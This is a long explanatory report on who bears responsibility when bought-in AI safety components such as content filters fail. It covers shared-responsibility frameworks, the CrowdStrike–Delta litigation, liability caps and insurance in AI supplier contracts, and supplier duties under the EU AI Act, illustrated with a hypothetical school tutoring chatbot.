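For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole application stack, including the safety systems. On Azure AI, it shares responsibility with the customer for the model's design, tuning and integration. If the Copilot standard had applied to Copilot Designer, Microsoft would have had to investigate the flaw that Shane Jones reported, regardless of who trained the model.

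Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished software because it requires the least expertise. The advice is reasonable for a school without engineers, although it also favours Microsoft's own products. The school would still have to set rules for using the software and teach people how it differs from ordinary programs.

The most detailed version of the shared responsibility model for AI is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards organisation OASIS Open. The framework describes eight roles and gives each component "exactly one accountable party". In its charts, the accountable party answers for the result, a responsible party does the work, and others support them. AWS had no AI version of its own model when CoSAI published the framework in May 2026.

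CoSAI assigns responsibility most clearly for instructions. A customer that builds on a hosted platform is responsible for its own system prompt, and the model maker is responsible for the safety instructions built into the model. If the customer buys finished software, the application developer is responsible for the system prompt.

Responsibility for content filters is less clear. One CoSAI chart makes the model maker accountable for content filtering and the organisation using the AI responsible for doing it, with the application developer in support. Another makes the application developer accountable for the application's safety systems and includes output filtering in that role. A rented self-harm filter could fall under either chart. *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, assigns content filtering, usage monitoring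 and audit logs to the integrator.

CoSAI expects attack tests of the model, the platform and the application. It asks suppliers for evidence such as red-team reports, which record deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. It makes the organisation using the AI accountable for monitoring how its staff use AI services, but also expects the company serving the model to monitor outputs for safety.

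### The division in the tutoring example

None of CoSAI's eight roles fits a company that supplies only a filter, so the school-software firm has gaps in the chart for its chatbot.

| Task | Closest published assignment | Owner in the tutoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | CoSAI: model maker | Model maker |
| Run the host's default filter | Microsoft, on its own platform | Cloud company |
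| Write the tutor's instructions | CoSAI: the platform's customer | School-software firm |
| Choose the self-harm filter and its threshold | ISACA: integrator; CoSAI: several parties | School-software firm |
| Keep the self-harm classifier accurate | No role for an outside filter company | None, unless the contract names the filter company |
| Announce changes to that classifier | CoSAI covers only changes to the model | None, unless the contract names the filter company |
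| Find messages that the filter and the model both miss | CoSAI: only a general duty to test the application | None named |
| Retest the chatbot after any supplier's update | CoSAI: customers evaluate models, with no stated duty to repeat this | None named |
| Watch for worrying chats and answer an alert at 11 p.m. | CoSAI: the organisation using the AI plans for incidents | Unclear: the firm or the school |

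Most of the unassigned tests naturally fall to the school-software firm, but it could carefully follow each supplier's document without finding an instruction to test the filter and the model together.

The last row is unclear because "customer" means the firm to the cloud company, but the school to the firm. The cloud company can say that watching over pupils is its customer's job, and the firm can say the same to the school. The school may believe the chatbot it bought does this. Each document looks complete to the two parties it covers, but nobody reads the girl's message that night.

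CoSAI's summary chart also appears to contradict itself. When a company runs its own model on rented machines, the chart gives the company "full accountability" for the application, with no default controls from the provider. Yet it describes the provider's part of the application layer as something the provider "owns and operates". The two labels may refer to different parts of the layer, but the company and the provider could each cite the chart against the other.

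### Settings and behaviour

The cloud model works best when someone can check whether a task has been done. A storage folder is either open to the public or not, and a program can check every folder once an hour. If an auditor finds an open folder, the customer can close it and prove that it is closed.

A model's behaviour is much harder to check. Suppose the tutor gives a harmful reply in one out of every 1,000 test conversations on average. A firm that runs 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If an update doubles the failure rate, a second run of 1,000 tests has about a 41% chance of showing one failure or none. The firm could test diligently before and after the update and conclude that nothing had changed.

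A supplier's changes can also create work for the customer, even when the chart dividing their responsibilities stays the same. When a filter company alters its classifier, for example, the customer may need to set a new threshold. In the cloud, by contrast, Amazon could not open a correctly closed storage folder by improving its hardware.

The contrast isn't absolute, because cloud permissions can interact in unexpected ways, and the OCC also criticised Capital One's risk assessment and handling of alerts, neither of which is a simple setting. A firm can also inspect parts of an AI application as it would a storage folder. The school-software firm can check which model version it is using, whether the filter is on, what the threshold is and whether its code holds messages back when the filter fails. It makes sense to assign responsibility for these checks in the same way as for cloud settings.

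The parties need to agree on who is responsible for the application's behaviour and what evidence will show that it is acceptable. They could agree on a set of test messages, the number of failures they will accept, and who repeats the test after a change. They would also need version records of the kind that would have helped to explain Tessa's replies.

These charts do not determine who pays for harm. CoSAI states that its framework assigns accountability but leaves consequences and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy. A supplier's published division of responsibilities may help a court understand what the parties expected, and a contract can make that division binding between them. The division cannot by itself remove the rights of a pupil or card applicant who never agreed to it.

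### Outsourcing in banking

Bank supervisors, by contrast, let a bank outsource a task but still hold it responsible for that task. In June 2023, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance that applies this principle to all kinds of suppliers. It tells banks to examine suppliers before signing a contract and to monitor them afterwards. The OCC's earlier penalty against Capital One followed the same principle, since renting computers from Amazon did not reduce the bank's duty to protect its customers.

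The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes the rule law for banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm that buys technology services remains "fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations and must keep a register of its technology contracts. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving the supplier.

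DORA also places some of the burden on suppliers. European supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly, with periodic fines if it does not cooperate. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The bank still answers to its own supervisor, but the cloud company must now also answer questions from an authority with more power than any single bank.

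Under the same approach, the school-software firm could not tell the girl's family that the filter company was to blame. The Hamm court took a similar approach when it decided that Aesthetify had to answer for its contractor. But this approach suits a large bank better than a small software company. Capital One had internal auditors, a board committee that received their reports and enough money to pay $270 million. A firm that pays $40,000 a year for a filter could hardly send auditors to the filter company, let alone to the model maker.

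DORA's audit rights partly address this weakness. The law requires every financial firm to ask for them, so a supplier that refuses risks losing a whole industry as customers, and a small bank does not have to rely on its own bargaining power. Schools have no similar advantage unless a government or a large group of schools sets common terms.

### Written lists for card payments

Under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a shop that outsources part of its payment system must record which of the standard's requirements each supplier handles, which the shop handles itself and which they share. Suppliers must give customers this information on request. Card companies and banks impose the standard through contracts on businesses that handle card data, though it is not a general law.

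Such a record is more specific than a cloud company's general model because it names the actual parties. It also starts from numbered requirements, so an assessor can look for any that nobody has accepted responsibility for. The shop must keep written agreements with its suppliers and check at least once a year that those suppliers are meeting the standard.

AI developers have no equally established list of requirements for protecting a teenager who uses a chatbot. CoSAI's charts could supply some entries, but a heading as broad as "content filtering" does not tell a filter company what it has to do on a particular date. The school-software firm could write more useful ones:

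- The filter company gives 30 days' notice before changing the classifier.
- The school-software firm then runs 1,000 saved messages through the old and new versions, with and without the model, and chooses a new threshold if necessary.
- The firm receives urgent alerts at night and telephones a contact whom the school has named.

The filter company might refuse to give advance notice of changes, because it may need to fix a dangerous fault the same day. The parties could allow urgent changes without notice if the company reports them within hours. If it still refused, the firm would at least know before launch that it had to detect changes itself, for example by sending the same saved messages to the filter every night and comparing the scores.

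## The CrowdStrike outage: a security supplier's liability under contract

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services lost systems at the same time because they had all bought the same security software. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, and he has since relied on a cap in the two companies' contract. AI suppliers use similar caps, so a deployer whose purchased safety filter fails could face the same argument.

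### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect and block activity that ordinary programs cannot. An error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of the Falcon software from time to time. Between releases it sends out small files of rules that describe newly discovered kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake five months old:

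- In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20.
- Tests missed the mismatch because every test rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to look for it. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same feature.
- On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. An automatic checker approved them because it assumed that the software would supply all 21.
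- The software tried to read a value that did not exist. No check stopped it from reading past the end of the list, and the computer crashed.

CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule, but it did not test each new rule the same way before release. It also did not try the two rules on a small group of computers before sending them to everyone else. Delta alleges that a test on a single machine would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's account makes this likely, because the software crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the rules covered.

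A filter company could make a similar mistake. For example, if every message in its test set came from an adult's account, its tests would miss an error in the code that handles accounts marked as children's.

### An update that customers could not refuse

Delta Air Lines (2024) states in its complaint that it had not enabled automatic updates, but it still received the rule files. After the outage, CrowdStrike began letting customers choose when and where to install these files.

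CrowdStrike had a good reason to send rules quickly, since a customer who waits a week for a new rule is exposed to the new attack for a week. But a company could have accepted an hour of that risk on its check-in computers, for example, while it ran the rules on a few office machines first.

The two companies also disagree about what the rule files were. Microsoft tests and certifies software that runs in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike submits each new version of Falcon for certification with the latest rule files, but it sends later files straight to customers, and one of these was enough to crash a computer. CrowdStrike describes the files as configuration data, not code. Delta argues that they changed how the certified software behaved and so avoided Microsoft's tests.

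### Delta's losses and Delta's systems

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The outage disrupted travel for 1.4 million Delta passengers, Stempel (2025) reports in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Delta says the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, and that it saved $50 million on fuel.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the length of the disruption on Delta's outdated computer systems and its refusal of help. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The US Department of Transportation classed the disruption as "controllable" by Delta, according to the encyclopedia article *2024 Delta Air Lines disruption*. That classification concerns Delta's responsibility to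 its passengers, not whether CrowdStrike must reimburse it. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the department has since closed its investigation.

The argument about Delta's systems could reduce the claim substantially, but the cap could reduce it much more. If the losses were spread evenly over the five days and a court held that Delta should have recovered in three, CrowdStrike would still be responsible for about $300 million before the cap. In August 2024, CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press article *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

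The June 2022 contract limits each company's liability and excludes "indirect, incidental, punitive, or consequential damages". Such an exclusion can matter even without a cap. The cost of repairing a crashed computer is probably a direct loss, but CrowdStrike could argue that revenue lost from cancelled flights is consequential.

### The ruling of May 2025

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. CrowdStrike asked Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe to dismiss every claim except breach of contract, the one to which the cap most clearly applies. CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims* quotes CrowdStrike's argument that Delta could not "convert a claim for breach of the Agreement into a series of tort claims". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or trespass, that does not depend on a contract. Ellerbe ruled on 16 May 2025.

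| Claim | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues, because CrowdStrike did not challenge it |
| Gross negligence | Continues |
| Computer trespass | Continues |
| Fraud | Continues only over an alleged promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" |
| Product liability and deceptive business practices | Delta had already withdrawn both |

Transportation Today reports that Ellerbe dismissed the entire fraud claim, but KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* and TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge* report that part of it survived.

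CrowdStrike's main argument was Georgia's economic loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses that arise from a contract. Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the rule. She observed that Delta and CrowdStrike were both "successful, sophisticated business entities" and could have agreed to avoid it.

The trespass claim survived because Delta alleged that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike knowingly entered its computers anyway. The gross negligence claim survived because of an alleged "confidential relationship" between the companies, according to CrowdStrike's account in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*. Courts rarely find such a relationship of special trust between two businesses, so Delta may struggle to prove one.

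None of this determines how much Delta can recover. CrowdStrike's lawyer still expects the contract to cap any liability in the "single-digit-millions", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still exchanging evidence. No trial or settlement is known to have followed.

### When gross negligence defeats a cap

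Georgia law defines gross negligence as a lack of even slight care. The state's courts generally enforce contract clauses that protect a company from ordinary negligence claims, but not clauses that protect it from gross negligence claims. Proving gross negligence could therefore be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Delta, unless the economic loss rule blocks the claim first.

To show gross negligence, Delta can point to the missing test and the update's release to everyone at once. It can also quote CrowdStrike's president, who said while accepting a mock award for "Most Epic Fail" at a hacking conference that the company had done things "horribly wrong". CrowdStrike can answer that it ran automated tests, a stress test and a checker, all of which missed the same fault. A company that tests badly has usually taken at least slight care, so gross negligence will be harder to prove than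 the president's apology might suggest.

New York's highest court applied the same principle to a safety supplier in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992). A fire-alarm company had failed to pass on an alarm from a Manhattan skyscraper. The court held that if the company had been grossly negligent, its contract could neither exclude its liability nor limit it to a small sum. It left the question of gross negligence for trial.

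A filter that misses 10% of harmful messages would not come close to meeting this standard. A filter company would be at greater risk if several schools had told it that its classifier was scoring every message zero and it had left the service running for a month without investigating.

Courts may also refuse to apply a cap when the supplier deliberately caused the harm or lied about its product. In some countries, they can review standard terms for fairness even between businesses. English law requires many caps in standard terms to be reasonable, and German law usually prevents a supplier from using standard terms to limit its liability for gross negligence or for injuries. American courts are more willing to enforce the terms a business signed, but they may refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided term that the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate.

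### What the passengers could claim

Delta's passengers had not signed the contract with CrowdStrike, so the contract's liability cap did not bind them. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike in a federal court in Texas for negligence and public nuisance. They wanted compensation for new flights, hotel rooms, medication and missed work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025).

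The court dismissed the case in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act bars state-law claims related to airline services. A press release from CrowdStrike (2025) quotes the court's view that the bar applies even when passengers sue the supplier instead of the airline. The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026).

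Passengers have done somewhat better against Delta. In May 2025 a federal judge in Atlanta let a proposed class action over refused refunds go ahead, and in January 2026 passengers won permission to revive some claims that had failed (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). If Delta has to pay them, it will have to recover that money from CrowdStrike under a contract the passengers never saw.

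The aviation law would not affect a family suing over a school chatbot. Outside aviation, a security supplier may be liable to people further down the supply chain. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss negligence and gross negligence claims that Celsius, a failed cryptocurrency lender, brought against the internet-security company Cloudflare over access keys for another business's platform, BadgerDAO. European Union product liability law also restricts contract terms that would take away a victim's rights.

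### What AI suppliers promise

CrowdStrike now also sells protection for AI applications. In September 2025 it bought Pangea, whose software screens what goes into and comes out of AI models. The table compares the usual terms for CrowdStrike's cloud services with standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had published by the end of 2025. The terms for Pangea's products may differ. Suppliers revise their terms, and large customers often negotiate their own.

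| Supplier | Warranty | Cap | Indemnity for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The service works materially as documented | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property |
| Anthropic | "As is", apart from any express promises | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Much the same |
| Microsoft, including Azure's filters | The service meets its published availability target | Fees paid for the product in the previous 12 months | Intellectual-property claims, with conditions for AI output |
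| CrowdStrike | General industry standards, and materially as documented | Set in each contract; single-digit millions for Delta, by its lawyer's account | Claims that its products infringe intellectual property |

None of these warranties sets a detection rate. A filter can be available all year and work as documented while missing a third of the messages about self-harm. The school-software firm would have a much stronger claim if its contract stated that the filter would catch at least 90% of an agreed set of test messages at a given threshold.

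The indemnities would not help with an injured pupil either, because they cover intellectual property. OpenAI's terms also require the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims that arise from the customer's application. The cap does not apply to either side's indemnities, so if the girl's family sued OpenAI over the tutoring chatbot, OpenAI could try to recover the whole cost from the school-software firm, while the firm's own claim for a faulty service would be limited to a year's fees. OpenAI's cap does have an exception for gross negligence, so a customer who could prove it would not have to persuade a court to set the cap aside.

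OpenAI and Anthropic make customers responsible for deciding whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it, and Microsoft tells customers of its filters to do their own testing. These duties give a supplier another defence. If the school-software firm never tested the self-harm filter, the filter company could argue that testing it as instructed would have revealed the gap.

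The suppliers differ more on notice of changes. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which gives customers time to test a replacement. The moderation filters from OpenAI and Microsoft can change while customers are using them. CrowdStrike's customers now have more control than users of either filter, because they can delay new rules and subscribe to notes describing them. A customer of an online filter can delay a change only if the supplier keeps the old version running.

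### A promise tied to safeguards

Microsoft does accept a large risk for its customers in one area, copyright. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft will defend a business customer sued for copyright infringement over the output of a covered AI product, and will pay any resulting judgment or settlement without the usual cap on its liability.

The promise depends on the customer's safeguards. A customer that builds its own application on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service must, among other things:

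- instruct the model not to infringe copyright;
- test the application for infringing output and keep a report of the results;
- use Microsoft's detectors for protected text or code and for attempts to bypass the model's rules, where they apply.

A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it met the conditions. When Microsoft adds a safeguard for an existing service, customers normally have six months to adopt it. OpenAI's indemnity for output similarly does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features.

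A company that sells a self-harm filter could make the same kind of promise. It might cover the school-software firm's losses up to $1 million if the firm checks every message and reply, keeps the threshold at or below 0.5 and repeats an agreed test after each update. The firm would lose that protection if it turned off the filter for *Romeo and Juliet* and forgot to turn it back on. This would give both companies a reason to keep the filter working, and meeting the conditions would produce the records needed to explain a failure.

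A filter company may be less willing than Microsoft to take this risk, because a self-harm claim, unlike a copyright claim, may be about a death. But security suppliers already offer something similar. CrowdStrike gives Falcon Complete customers a limited warranty that covers certain costs if attackers get in, and it has insured itself against having to pay.

### A $24,000 filter and a $2 million loss

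Suppose the school-software firm pays $24,000 a year for its self-harm filter, and the contract caps the filter company's liability at twelve months' fees. The filter fails, a court orders the school-software firm to pay $2 million, and everyone agrees the filter company was entirely to blame.

- Loss: $2,000,000
- Most that the firm can recover: $24,000
- Loss left with the firm: $1,976,000

The firm recovers 1.2% of its loss from the company that caused it. It could recover even less, because many caps depend on fees already paid. If the firm pays monthly and the filter fails after two months, it has paid $4,000. It recovers that amount and bears the other $1,996,000 itself.

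How the contract defines the fees can matter as much as the multiple. Suppose the firm buys the filter from a cloud company that it also pays $300,000 a year for hosting. The firm could recover up to $324,000 if the cap is based on all fees under the agreement, but at most $24,000 if the cap is based on fees for the product that failed.

Businesses often negotiate a higher cap for particular failures, such as a data breach. At five times the annual fee, the cap here would be $120,000, and the firm would still bear $1,880,000. A small deployer would do better to ask for a fixed cap based on the harm the filter is meant to prevent, or to buy insurance for that amount.

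### The suppliers' case for caps

A filter company that charges $24,000 a year cannot take on unlimited liability for its customers' losses. It may not know whether a customer uses the filter for recipe comments or for messages from suicidal teenagers, and it cannot see how much the customer would lose in an hour without service. Delta knew how much a day of cancelled flights would cost, and was better placed than CrowdStrike to prepare spare systems or buy insurance.

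One mistake can also hurt many customers at once. A filter company with 1,000 customers, each paying $24,000 a year, has annual revenue of $24 million. If a bad update cost only 20 of them $2 million each, full compensation would be $40 million and might bankrupt the company. The other 980 customers would then lose their filter.

These are good reasons for some limit, but they do not justify one as low as a year's fees for every kind of failure. A filter company that advertises to schools cannot claim that it did not know schools would use its product. A very low cap also weakens the supplier's incentive to prevent easily avoided mistakes, and only the supplier can test an update before it reaches anyone. CrowdStrike only needed to try its new rules on a few of its own computers, while each customer would have needed a way to intercept a file it did not know was coming.

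A cap does not remove the incentive completely. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* and its later quarterly report together show about $196 million in expenses from the incident up to April 2026, after insurance and excluding the special offers it made to keep customers. That is roughly twenty times what CrowdStrike's lawyer thinks it could owe Delta. But CrowdStrike's failure was widely reported, whereas a filter that misses a few more messages each day without anyone noticing may cost its supplier nothing.

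### What insurance covers and excludes

After the outage, Fortune (2024) reported advice that companies agree on liability wording before signing, require extra approval for suppliers' updates and consider insurance. Many cyber policies cover income lost when a supplier's system fails, usually after a waiting period of several hours. Such a policy would help a school-software firm if a supplier's failure took its chatbot offline for two days.

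An insurer may dispute a claim even when the policy covers outages. United Airlines' cyber insurer has refused to pay for losses from the CrowdStrike outage, arguing that third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. CrowdStrike, by contrast, expects its insurers to cover in full the settlement offers it made to some customers.

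An injury to a pupil is harder to insure than an outage. Cyber policies often exclude bodily injury, as do many policies for professional mistakes. General liability policies normally cover bodily injury, but since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes harm arising from generative AI. A firm could therefore hold all three policies and still have no cover for a harmful reply from its chatbot.

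Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla launched cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Such a policy may not cover injuries, and the insurer may measure performance against a test from before the contract began. A school-software firm would need to ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers injury to a pupil after a bought-in filter misses a message, and whether cover continues after the supplier changes the filter.

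## The EU AI Act: duties between providers and their suppliers

A small firm usually has to accept the terms its suppliers offer. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, limits this for products it calls *high-risk*. The company responsible for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help they will give it, and regulators will be able to fine suppliers that do not cooperate. But these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and they do not cover many consumer chatbots.

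The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, and the new wording took effect on 27 July.

### The legal roles

The Act assigns duties by role, and one company can hold several roles. The definitions below follow *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

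| Role | Who holds it | In the tutoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an AI system | Whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The school-software firm |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The same, for a model that can serve many purposes | The model maker |
| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes | The school |
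| Third-party supplier | Whoever supplies a part or service used in a high-risk system | The filter company, the model maker and the cloud company, if the chatbot becomes high-risk |

The school is a deployer even though the school-software firm runs the chatbot. The filter company is probably a provider too, because a classifier that predicts whether a message concerns self-harm fits the Act's broad definition of an AI system. A company outside the EU has the same duties if it sells its system there.

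### What makes a system high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy, or is itself such a product. The law must also require an independent body to assess the product.

An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and education. The education entry includes systems intended to evaluate what pupils have learned. A chatbot that explains algebra to a pupil who asks for help is probably not covered, but one that grades her progress and uses the result to decide what she studies next may be, because the entry also covers evaluations used to steer a pupil's learning.

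Listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, are exempt. A program that corrects the spelling in a teacher's finished comments might qualify, but one that proposes the grade probably would not. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasons and register the system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, released draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft could make the exemption narrower than many providers expect.

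### Dates after the delay

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready. Article 25, which governs relations between providers and suppliers, is among the postponed rules.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
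| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including marking examinations | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private school could therefore keep using a marking program that its supplier launched in November 2027, as long as the design didn't change significantly.

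This gives suppliers a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even when a redesign would fix faults. It is also unclear whether a filter company can end the exemption by retuning its classifier. A small adjustment probably isn't a significant change to the design of the marking program, but a change like Tessa's, from scripted to generated replies, probably would be.

### The tutor becomes an examiner

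Suppose a school in Ireland has used the tutoring chatbot for a year. In January 2028 the school starts giving pupils' exam answers to the chatbot and recording the marks it returns. The school-software firm has sold the chatbot only as a tutor.

Under paragraph 1 of Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

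- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The school has done the last of these. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents, and none of the firm's documents mentioned marking. The school has therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. If the firm had advertised the chatbot as a way to save teachers time on marking, the firm would have been the provider of the high-risk system from the start.

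A school that becomes a provider must manage the system's risks, check its accuracy, keep technical documents and logs, arrange human oversight, and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For educational uses, the school may do this last assessment itself, but it still needs information that only its suppliers have.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Read literally, this definition could cover a filter company retuning a classifier used in a school's marking system, which would make the company the system's provider. A regulator would probably reject that reading, since the company changed only its own product and may not know that the school uses it for marking. The school can reduce the uncertainty by describing expected filter updates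 in its original assessment and stating how it will test them.

### What the first provider must hand over

Once the school becomes the provider, the school-software firm stops being the provider of that specific system. Paragraph 2 requires the firm to cooperate closely with the school and to supply the information, technical access and help that the school needs to comply. The amendment added three examples, which AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a page on the Commission's advice site, marks as amended text. Where relevant, the firm must:

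- provide technical documentation good enough for the school to assess whether it complies;
- tell the school about known limitations and failure modes;
- give the school targeted access, including for testing and validation.

For example, if the firm knows that its chatbot scores long answers too highly, it has to tell the school. It does not have to publish its code, because Article 25 preserves trade secret protection.

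This duty would not have helped NEDA learn about Tessa's new feature, even if the charity had been in Europe. It arises only when someone new becomes the provider of a high-risk system. NEDA did not take over that role from Cass, and a chatbot for preventing eating disorders would probably not have been high-risk unless it counted as a medical device.

The firm can also opt out of paragraph 2 by clearly specifying that its chatbot is not to be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in the instructions such as "Do not use this product to mark examinations" may be enough. If the school uses the chatbot to mark examinations anyway, it becomes the provider but has no right to the firm's help under paragraph 2.

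It is fair to let the firm refuse a use it never designed or tested the chatbot for, and the opt-out also gives the school a useful warning. But the paragraph makes no exception for a firm that keeps renewing subscriptions for 50 schools after learning that they are ignoring its instruction. Regulators could look at the firm's advertising and sales talks to see whether it really meant to exclude marking.

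The opt-out is also awkwardly drafted because it cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. Read literally, the text would make a firm that opts out give up that release. Legislators do not seem to have intended this, since the paragraph's closing words mention only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation.

### The written agreement with the filter company

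Under paragraph 4, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The standard for what the supplier should provide is the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

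A self-harm filter may seem irrelevant to marking, but it can stop an answer from reaching the model. Suppose 2,000 pupils' answers pass through it, including 200 about *Romeo and Juliet*. It wrongly blocks 10% of the *Romeo and Juliet* answers and 1% of the others:

- *Romeo and Juliet* answers blocked: 10% of 200 = 20
- Other answers blocked: 1% of 1,800 = 18
- Overall share blocked: 38 ÷ 2,000 = 1.9%

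If the filter company reports only the 1.9%, the school cannot tell that pupils who chose Shakespeare are ten times as likely to have their answers blocked. A hate-speech filter could cause a similar problem for an essay on gay history, because of the effect Hartmann and colleagues measured for identity words.

A paper by Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes what suppliers might share for each of the provider's main duties. Applied to the filter, his proposals would look roughly like this:

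| The provider's duty | What the filter company could supply |
|---|---|
| Manage risks | The filter's intended use, the risks found so far and the tests done |
| Check the data | The kinds of text used for training and testing, and the results of bias tests |
| Ensure accuracy | Error rates, how they vary by language and subject, and what makes them worse |
| Keep logs | The score and filter version for each answer |
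| Monitor the system in use | Notice of updates and newly discovered weaknesses |
| Report serious incidents | Quick answers, and news of similar incidents at other customers |

Schnurr would limit each request to what the provider needs for a specific duty. The school could therefore ask for error rates on English essays but probably not for the classifier's code. He adds that suppliers must provide some information without being asked, because a customer cannot request details of an update it has not heard about. If OpenAI or Microsoft supplied the filter for a high-risk system, this could conflict with their practice of retuning filters without changing the version customers see.

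The duty does not cover third parties that release tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. A school that used such a filter could not demand an agreement from its developers. The exemption is reasonable for a volunteer who publishes a small program, but it leaves the provider to do all the testing.

This exception does not cover general-purpose models, so even a company that gives its model away under an open licence seems to need an agreement with every provider that builds a high-risk system on it. The company may not know who has downloaded the model, and the Act does not explain how it and those providers should find each other.

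### Product manufacturers and safety components

Under paragraph 3, the manufacturer of a regulated product becomes the provider of a high-risk AI safety component if the component reaches the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name later. For example, a medical-device company that builds in another developer's AI alarm and sells it under its own name cannot leave the provider's duties to that developer.

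The EU has just changed its definition of a *safety component*, which determines whether a content filter can count as one. Both the old and new versions, shown together in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, cover a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The new version adds that a part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks.

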